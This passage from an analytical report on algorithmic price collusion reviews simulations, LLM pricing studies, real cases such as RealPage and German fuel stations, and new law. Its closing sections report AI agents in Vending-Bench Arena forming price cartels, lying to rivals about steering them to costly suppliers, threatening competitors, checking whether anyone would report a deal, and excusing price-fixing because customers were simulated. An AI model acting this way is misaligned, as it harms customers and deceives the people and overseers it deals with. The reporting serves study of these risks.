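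To look for the punishment rule, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off in their converged pairs and forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This benefits the rival, yet the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same earlier. These price cuts don't rule out punishment, since a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an upward one.

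Their stronger objection concerns the return to high prices. Once learning is off, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 states eventually lead to the same price or cycle of prices. Such a pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance, so its return is not evidence of forgiveness after a punishment. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned 70% of the time, although they took about 14 rounds instead of 5.

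Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the sellers with a grim-trigger seller, which really does punish any undercutting for the rest of the game, and 77% undercut it within four rounds.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best long-run plan against each frozen partner. On average, it would earn 17.5% more than the seller's actual play, which seems to contradict the 0.2% loss in the original study. They interpret the original calculation as testing a single price change, after which the seller went back to its learned strategy. That strategy is poor in states the seller has rarely visited, so a price cut can look unprofitable even if it would be profitable with better pricing afterward. Differences in training also explain part of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping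 rule, the available gain was 10.4%, although five pairs are too few to tell how typical that is.

The price war is partly a deterrent, because it makes a simple one-round undercut unprofitable. But it does not protect the sellers against a rival that can plan several moves ahead. Customers pay the high price whether or not the sellers are protected, but it matters to a firm whether a cleverer competitor can exploit its software.

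### High prices without threats

Programs that cannot punish can also keep prices high. Suppose two phone charger sellers do not remember past prices, and each only keeps an estimate of what a high price and a low price earn. If both happened to charge the low price in the same early rounds, each estimates that a low price earns $100. If both now charge the high price, each earns $300. Undercutting would earn $500, but a seller that has stopped experimenting will not discover this, because its estimate for the low price comes from rounds when its rival's price was also low.

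In theoretical work summarized by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Banchio and Mantegazza showed that learners who adapt together make correlated errors, and that this correlation alone can keep prices high. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that high prices disappear among short-sighted sellers if each seller updates its estimate for every price after every round, using what that price would have earned. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough showed no collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning with limited experimentation can sustain high prices whether or not those prices fit the sellers' equilibrium incentives.

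These results make high prices weaker evidence of punishment. They don't show that Calvano and colleagues' sellers failed in this way, because those sellers had a memory and responded to price cuts. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates their study as only "weak positive" evidence and notes that finer price steps reduced the profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly found that sellers with 15 possible prices covered 64% of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price, but only 23% with 200 possible prices and the same amount of training.

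### The objection about training time

The programs took between about 400,000 and several million rounds to converge. In one typical setting the average was 850,000, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. No firm would let a program choose prices largely at random for that long. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices start to rise much earlier.

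Firms could train their software in a simulation and release it afterwards, but then it would meet rivals it had never trained with. In two studies, what simulated sellers had learned was useful mainly with the partners they had trained with. Calvano and colleagues paired converged sellers with new partners and let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% and recovered only partly, after tens of thousands more rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning turned off, and the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

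### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid this problem because they start with some knowledge of markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied sellers based on GPT-4-era models in games of 300 rounds. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the models charged more than the competitive price under every version of the prompt, although the wording affected how much more. The result also held when product quality differed and when demand varied at random. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues still cited the study as a preprint.

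The sellers in Fish and colleagues' study were nearly identical. Keppo and colleagues studied what happens when sellers differ, using the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompt listed the cost, the discount factor, the seller's last stated plan and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. Each condition had ten runs of at most 1,000 rounds.

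A run counted as converged, and ended, once all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 rounds in a row. With two patient sellers (δ = 0.95), every run converged, after 195 rounds on average, at $1.80. Those 195 rounds include the 100-round test, so prices must have come together after roughly 95. Because the runs ended once prices converged, they cannot show whether the high prices would have lasted for thousands of rounds.

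| Sellers | Rounds to converge | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 195 | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 159 | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 151 | $1.58 | 7% |
| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 458 | $1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | did not converge | $1.51 | 2% |
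| Language model and active Q-learner | did not converge | $1.58 | 8% |

For the runs that did not converge, the price is the lowest one in round 1,000, averaged across runs.

The drop in price when one seller was short-sighted agrees with the grim-trigger threshold, which both sellers have to meet. Keppo and colleagues extend that threshold to sellers who may miss a price cut. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs used earlier give

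δ ≥ (5 − 3) / [(5 − 3) + ρ(3 − 1)] = 1 / (1 + ρ)

When ρ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.67 if the rival notices half of the cuts, and if the rival notices none, no seller is patient enough.

### Which seller came out ahead

Keppo and colleagues focus on how high prices were, but the prices in their example runs also show who gained. The logit formula gives the profits:

| Cheaper seller | Other seller | Cheaper seller's extra profit |
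|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, $1.60 | Patient, $1.65 | 13% |
| Sees rival's prices, $1.55 | Does not, $1.60 | 12% |
| Larger model, $1.75 | Smaller model, $1.80 | 15% |

In each case one seller settled on a price slightly below the other's and gained a lasting advantage, and both still earned more than under competition. The larger model earned about 0.343 a round, slightly more than its half of a perfect cartel's profit. In its written reasoning, it described staying just below the smaller model's price while avoiding a price war. Keppo and colleagues treat such passages as suggestive, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price. They see the larger model as a leader that makes high prices easier to coordinate. Each comparison rests on a single example run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

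### More sellers, and sellers of different kinds

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and concluded that five sellers ended only 3% above competition. But the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Solving the logit formula for each number gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Rounds to converge | Price | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
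|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | did not converge | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Five sellers found it harder to coordinate, but their customers still paid considerably more than under competition. The $1.51 is the lowest of the five prices, so the average was probably higher. Three sellers reached $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three. That is also a round number, so we can't tell whether they worked out the best cartel price or simply settled on an obvious one.

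Keppo and colleagues suggest that mixing language models with Q-learners prevents coordination because each cannot interpret the other's pricing. A simpler explanation is that the Q-learners had trained with other Q-learners and then met a new partner, which alone destroys most coordination between two Q-learners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put Q-learners in new pairings, the price index was 0.13. That corresponds to a price of about $1.53, close to the $1.51 Keppo and colleagues report for the frozen Q-learner. Pairing Q-learners from separate training runs would have been a useful control.

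Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the logit formula, each earned about 0.239 a round, only 7% more than under competition, although customers paid 57% more. Two short-sighted sellers charged $1.05, barely above cost and well below the equilibrium price of $1.47. Keppo and colleagues see these results as confirming the overall pattern, but GPT-5-mini priced badly in both cases. Its high prices are therefore weak evidence of skilled collusion, though they harm customers just as much.

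### Anthropic's game with a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had agreed on minimum prices. This collusion was explicit, unlike the tacit collusion in the experiments above. Agents running simulated vending businesses have formed similar price cartels.

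When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but matching prices don't establish it, because competition also drives every seller to the same price, just above cost, if the products are identical and customers always buy the cheapest. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how high the matched price was, which Anthropic's account doesn't give. The agreement on minimum prices is stronger evidence of collusion, although Anthropic doesn't report how many runs produced it or how long the agents kept to it.

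### When sellers choose quantities

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on the total. When one firm produces less, the price rises for every firm, including rivals that have not cut back, so each firm wants the others to cut production.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two copies of the same model each ran a firm that could make two products over 50 rounds. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main setting, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of its cheaper product. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, fell to 73% of its level in the one-round equilibrium.

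Under the demand formula, a firm could gain in the short run by breaking this arrangement. A firm that is a product's only seller earns the most by making 60 units, which sell at 70 each for a profit of 1,800. If the other firm added 20 units, the price would drop to 60. The other firm would earn 200 in that round, and the first firm's profit would fall by 600. Lin and colleagues report that the agents never returned to a market they had left, and interpret this as fear of retaliation. But they did not test this by forcing an agent to return, so the agents may have just stuck to a profitable habit. Many of the six models they tested divided the markets, but only a few also cut production enough to hurt customers.

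Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested GPT-4 against different opponents in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*. Against a firm that always produced its equilibrium quantity, GPT-4 settled at the equilibrium in all three runs. It did the same against a firm that always chose the best response to the previous round. But when two GPT-4 firms competed, in nine runs of 300 rounds, average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the equilibrium price and sometimes passed 200%.

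Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this was deliberate, because the firms had made nearly optimal investment decisions and could have returned to equilibrium in about three rounds of best responses. Neither point is conclusive. Investing the maximum was the best choice however much a firm produced, so deciding how much to invest was much easier than deciding how much to produce. The best-response calculation used a profit formula that the models never saw. GPT-4's success against the other two kinds of opponent is better evidence that it could optimize, but learning is harder against another language model that keeps changing its plans.

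Deshpande and Jacobson simulated a market of five GPT-4 firms of different sizes, and prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four larger firms held back production, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium quantity and gained most, earning over twice its equilibrium profit. When they replaced the two largest firms with best-response programs, prices fell almost to equilibrium.

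Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, varied the instructions instead, using Google's Gemini Pro. In one of their games, a firm earns its own output multiplied by 15 minus total output. Two firms each produce 5 in equilibrium and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each, but either could then earn 31.6 by producing 5.625. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium. Two agents given a goal covering many rounds and told that the game was not zero-sum moved from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds.

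The agents had considerable help in cooperating. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print is for a related game about sharing a resource. It explains why lower bids benefit everyone and tells the agent to signal cooperation, match it and punish exploitation. Agents given only a longer time horizon, without such advice, changed their output slowly, and their final output depended on their first move.

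Yao and colleagues also forced one firm to break the arrangement by producing 5.625. The other firm raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its rival cut back to 2.5. This looks more like real punishment and forgiveness than anything the Q-learners did, since the rival's generous cut restored cooperation instead of setting off a price war. But if the agents had a prompt like the printed one, they were following instructions to behave this way.

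Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from such differences in design. A language model has no incentive for restraint if it faces a program that never cooperates or is told to ignore the future. High prices appear when several patient language models face each other. The effect of information is less clear. Yao and colleagues found that groups of agents stopped cooperating and behaved erratically when they could see only total output. Deshpande and Jacobson's five firms also saw only the total but still kept prices well above equilibrium.

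## Pricing and trading software in real markets

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon for an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

Eisen watched the two prices from April 8 to 18 and worked out the rule behind each, which Druett (2011) quotes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

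1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.2684

At that rate the price doubles about every three days. Ten cycles give

$2,198,177.95 × 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ $23.7 million

and the price did peak at $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

Neither rule is foolish by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so bordeebook had to charge more than profnath. The trouble came from combining the rules, because two rules of this kind hold prices steady only if their factors multiply to exactly 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, prices would have fallen towards zero instead. Neither rule capped the price or depended on whether customers were buying.

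After the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 by April 23. The sellers had not colluded, but their prices were far above any competitive level. Used copies were available for $35.54, so probably nobody paid those prices, and it is hard to see how either seller gained from the spiral.

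### Gas stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available at German gas stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used Germany's detailed fuel price data to study what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same main title.

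There was no public record of which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each of these, they found the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

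Stations may buy pricing software when they already expect their profits to change, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. A brand's headquarters may also help its stations pay for new technology, which gives them a reason to adopt that has little to do with their local markets. Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for this support. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

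The effect depended on who else was nearby:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | 30% to almost 40% |

The higher figure comes from Clark and Ershov's description of the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* had accepted, and the lower one from MSI (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov. Even the higher figure is a small change in the price at the pump. If a station charges $1.40 for a liter and keeps 8 cents of it, a 40% higher margin raises the price by about 3 cents.

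The pattern in the table is better evidence about competition than the 15% average. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a station with no local rival should have profited from it too.

The increase also took time. Econlife (2020), summarizing an early version of the study, reports the researchers' hypothesis that the algorithms needed about a year to learn to keep prices high. The simulated Q-learning sellers typically took 850,000 rounds to train, while a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes in a year. If the German software did learn, it must have learned more efficiently than the simulated sellers or started with more knowledge. Clark and Ershov note that vendors say they train their programs on historical data first.

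### What the gas station study cannot show

Assad and colleagues never observed the software itself, so a station that changed its pricing for another reason, such as a new manager, could count as an adopter. The comparison between brands also assumes that a brand's rollout affected margins only through the software. If the brand changed its general pricing policy at the same time, the estimate would include that effect too.

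The data also do not show whether competing stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two neighboring stations share a supplier, their prices might be high because the supplier designed its software to produce high prices, or because it could use both stations' data. Neighbors with different suppliers would more closely resemble the simulated sellers that learned separately. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software to distinguish these cases.

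In markets where every gas station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices. Their response to price increases did not change. Clark and Ershov compare this to a strategy of punishing anyone who undercuts. But a seller competing normally would also match a price cut to keep its customers.

Software can even raise prices without any punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that this can happen when one seller changes its prices faster than another. Take a made-up market in which each of two stations sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and fuel costs them nothing. Working out the best prices gives:

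| | Slower station's price | Faster station's price | Slower station's profit | Faster station's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| One sees the other's price and reacts at once | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

The slower station knows that its rival will follow any price cut, so it has less reason to cut and charges more. The faster station then keeps its price slightly lower. Both earn more than before, and the faster one has a lasting advantage.

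This explanation predicts higher prices when only one station adopts, but Assad and colleagues found no such increase in small markets. Brown and MacKay also show that if all sellers use fast algorithms, they can sustain collusive prices without the usual strategies of collusion, which fits the finding better. But a fixed rule for responding to a rival's price changes should start to work as soon as both stations have it, so the year's delay favors learning as the explanation. The delay is fairly weak evidence, because the adoption dates are inferred.

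### The flash crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the two main market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The details below come from its executive summary, as reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010).

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast that meant selling. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

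Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much at any time. Once they had built up about 3,300 contracts, they began to sell as well. This increased the trading volume, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, a program with a 9% target sells 900 in the next. If the volume rises to 30,000, it sells 2,700, even if the extra trades are the same contracts going back and forth.

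By 2:45 much of the trading was of this kind. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The E-mini fell 1.7% in those 14 seconds and more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

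At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the safeguard takes effect when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then holds an auction to find a new starting price. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price soon began to climb.

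The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept running, selling the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51 while prices rose quickly. The size of the sale alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. The missing buyers mattered too, and the timing suggests that the pause helped bring them back, although a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause.

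Pauses also made matters worse in individual stocks. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after sharp price moves so that staff could check what was happening. When many of them stopped at once, some stocks had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder offers that nobody expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. Other shares sold for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. A pause for the whole market gives buyers time to return, but when traders pause separately, the others have to keep trading without them. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt a stock on every US exchange for five minutes after a 10% swing within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes.

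Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their behavior during the crash. On all four days, these traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell. The combined holdings of high-frequency traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Programs that had caused no visible trouble days earlier could therefore take part in a crash without malfunctioning or changing strategy.

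In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Other researchers dispute parts of the official account. Some found signs of trouble in the order flow hours before the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never placed orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were of that type.

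The high-frequency traders had a lasting advantage over slower ones on ordinary days. When they were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. They could buy at old prices before slower traders had time to update them, which cost the slower traders money.

### RealPage and the shared adviser

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage and some landlords, alleging that RealPage collected private information from competing landlords and ran it through its software to align their rents.

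This differs from two programs learning to respond to each other. Suppose the two phone charger shops hire the same consultant, who sees both shops' books and advises both on their prices. The consultant can recommend the high price to both from the first day, without threats or trial and error. Each shop would still earn more by charging the low price while the other followed the advice. The arrangement is therefore more stable if the shops accept recommendations automatically, or if the consultant can quickly see when a shop ignores them.

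Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Fisher (2025) lists similar lawsuits over hotel rooms, health insurance payments and another rental program, Yardi. In the housing and hotel cases, the plaintiffs claim that the software raised prices and left more units empty.

The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, as Rico (2025) reported. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. Its main commitments, as CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* and ProPublica describe them, were to:

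- stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents
- train its models only on data that is at least a year old
- stop surveying landlords for private information
- turn off automatic acceptance of recommendations unless a user chooses it
- accept a court-appointed monitor

The data restrictions would make it harder for the software to track what rivals are charging now, but they do not prevent it from using public listings to recommend high rents to many landlords in the same city.

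A federal judge in North Carolina gave final approval to a settlement with the landlord Greystar on March 2, 2026, according to Fowler (2026), in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*. The court approved RealPage's own settlement with the department and the states in May, though MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. By July 1 the judge had also issued a final judgment covering another landlord, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). When RealPage settled, CRE Daily noted that a separate class action in Tennessee would continue. Because RealPage settled with the department, the judge never had to decide whether its software had raised rents.

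### What competition law requires

High prices are not illegal in themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. California's Cartwright Act is similar, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the firms made such an agreement.

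In the RealPage case, there were obvious places to look for an agreement, since landlords gave their data to a common intermediary and received its recommendations. Fisher notes that earlier cases treated sharing sensitive prices through an intermediary as a possible violation, particularly if the information was private, detailed or about future plans. Anthropic's simulated sellers, which agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, also left the kind of messages that investigators look for.

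Two firms that separately buy or build pricing programs leave no evidence of communication. Their programs may learn to keep prices high even if the firms never communicate, and Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting software independently would not break competition law in most countries. They give two reasons why authorities have focused on communication rather than prices. First, it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, because costs or demand may explain it. Second, when people collude, their pricing rule is in their heads, where an investigator can't inspect it.

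Because a program's rule is easier to examine, some economists have proposed that authorities prohibit particular pricing rules or test programs in simulated markets before firms use them. In Clark and Ershov's example, a test would flag a program that punishes a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high.

The simulated sellers described earlier show why such a test would be hard to design. If the test tried only price cuts, the Q-learning sellers' response would look like targeted punishment, although most of them also cut prices after a rival's increase. The same test would pass programs that keep prices high but cannot punish. An investigator also cannot read a language model's pricing rule in its code, because the rule depends on the model's parameters and the prompt.

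In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested other approaches in case evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. Firms accused of prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute to it, and liability might extend to the companies that supply the algorithms. Supplier liability would help when competing firms share a supplier, but not when they build their own programs.

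### California's new law

California's AB 325, which amends the Cartwright Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to every industry, whereas New York's law on pricing algorithms covers only rental housing (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*). AB 325 covers "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb defines as algorithms that have at least two users and use competitors' data. The data can be public, according to Alston & Bird (2025), so in this respect the law goes further than the RealPage settlement.

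AB 325 makes three main changes:

- It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.
- It prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends.
- It lowers the amount of detail that plaintiffs need to get a conspiracy claim past an early motion to dismiss.

A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

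Law firms disagree about how much this changes. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) treats coercion as a new basis for liability. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may prohibit only what the Cartwright Act already covered, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. The lower standard for starting a case could matter more in practice, because plaintiffs usually can't see a company's software or messages until they have met it. Morgan Lewis notes that it is still unclear whether federal courts will apply that standard to Cartwright Act claims.

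The definition of a common algorithm might also cover two shops that each give the same commercial language model the other's public prices and ask it what to charge. The shops would still be liable only if there was an agreement or coercion. Two shops that each use their own program fall outside the definition, no matter how high their prices rise, and a plaintiff would have to show an agreement under the older rules.

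## Rival vending businesses and the agreements they break

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench Arena as the competitive version of a single-player test called Vending-Bench 2. Agents in the Arena email their rivals, and some have proposed price cartels in plain English, whereas two firms that use separate pricing programs may leave no agreement for a court to find. The agents have also broken many of the agreements they made.

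In the single-player test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers can overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers can ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the test ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which is more than a model can process at once, so it has to rely partly on its own notes.

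In the Arena, every model has a vending machine at the same location. The models can email each other, trade goods and send each other money, but each is scored only on its own final bank balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The prompt tells the models to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. They can complain to management, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every complaint in the July 2026 games got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon". Nobody intervened. The Arena therefore shows how models behave when told to win and left unsupervised, and a model that cheats in it is not clearly disobeying its instructions.

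The models also make many decisions besides setting prices, unlike in the pricing experiments described earlier. A model can finish first because it bought stock cheaply or kept its machine full, regardless of what happened between it and its rivals.

### Who won

The table shows results from five rounds in 2026. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and xAI makes Grok. Opus and Fable are versions of Anthropic's Claude. The July balances are approximate and come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized another outlet's article.

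| Round | Result |
|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Opus 4.7 |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 finished ahead of Fable 5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol $7,400, Opus 5 $7,000, Kimi K3 $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

In each of these rounds, the OpenAI model finished ahead of the newest Claude model in the game. OpenAI's record is consistent, but it doesn't show that any one model can hold a lead, because the line-up changed every time and a newer version soon replaced each winner. GPT-5.5 comes closest to showing this, since it beat a different Claude model in each of three rounds.

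Final balances are also a poor measure of lasting advantage, because a single mistake can determine them. In one run, Opus 4.8 sent a supplier more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership", enough to put a model far behind a rival that otherwise earned the same.

No model dominated in September. GPT-6 Sol took 40% of the combined profit and the other two about 30% each, not counting the $500 that each started with. Each made less than it had alone, by 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Lower prices may be part of the reason, which would be good for customers, but sellers also earn less when they share the same customers.

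The rounds are short too. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. If three players were equally good, the chance that a particular one would win at least three games out of four is

4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 1/9

so one of the three would do so in a third of all such rounds. The better evidence for GPT-6 Sol's strength is the size of its lead, about $2,400, and its equally clear lead over the same two models in the single-player test.

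### How the cartels formed

Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel in February 2026 that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model also sent its rivals to expensive suppliers, and months later in the simulation it denied having done so. When rivals were desperate for stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup.

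Such tactics are impossible in a game where sellers can only set prices. They could also lead to domination more easily than a price war, because their effects carry over to later rounds. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That competitor would then have little chance to recover by changing its own play. But Fable 5 finished last in its round, so there is no sign that the plan helped it much.

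Opus 4.8 was more of a follower. When a rival suggested coordinating prices, it considered whether anyone would report it, since the models had a tool for reporting unfair behavior. It decided that the simulation allowed this kind of deal, agreed, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. If a can costs the business $1 and used to sell for $2, that increase raises the profit on each can sold by 68%.

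Opus 4.8 also threatened rivals who cut their prices. In one message, it warned a competitor that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast it in a price war, then asked the competitor to restore its old prices. Researchers had to infer from price data whether the Q-learning sellers were punishing anyone, whereas Opus 4.8 stated the offense, the punishment and how to avoid it. The message alone does not show that Opus 4.8 would have carried out the threat, since a price war would have cost it money too.

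In the June round, Fable 5 started every cartel across five games. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in its earlier round against Opus 4.7, so a model that refuses to join cartels in one set of games may still join them in another.

Fable 5 sent at least twelve times as many emails trying to coordinate with other agents as Opus 4.8 did. This was partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents overall, but the share that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

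Andon Labs also tested the two models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the results suggest but do not establish that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude.

Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered offering a rival a pricing agreement and presenting it as "market stabilization". The model often excused such conduct on the grounds that its customers were simulated.

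### The July round

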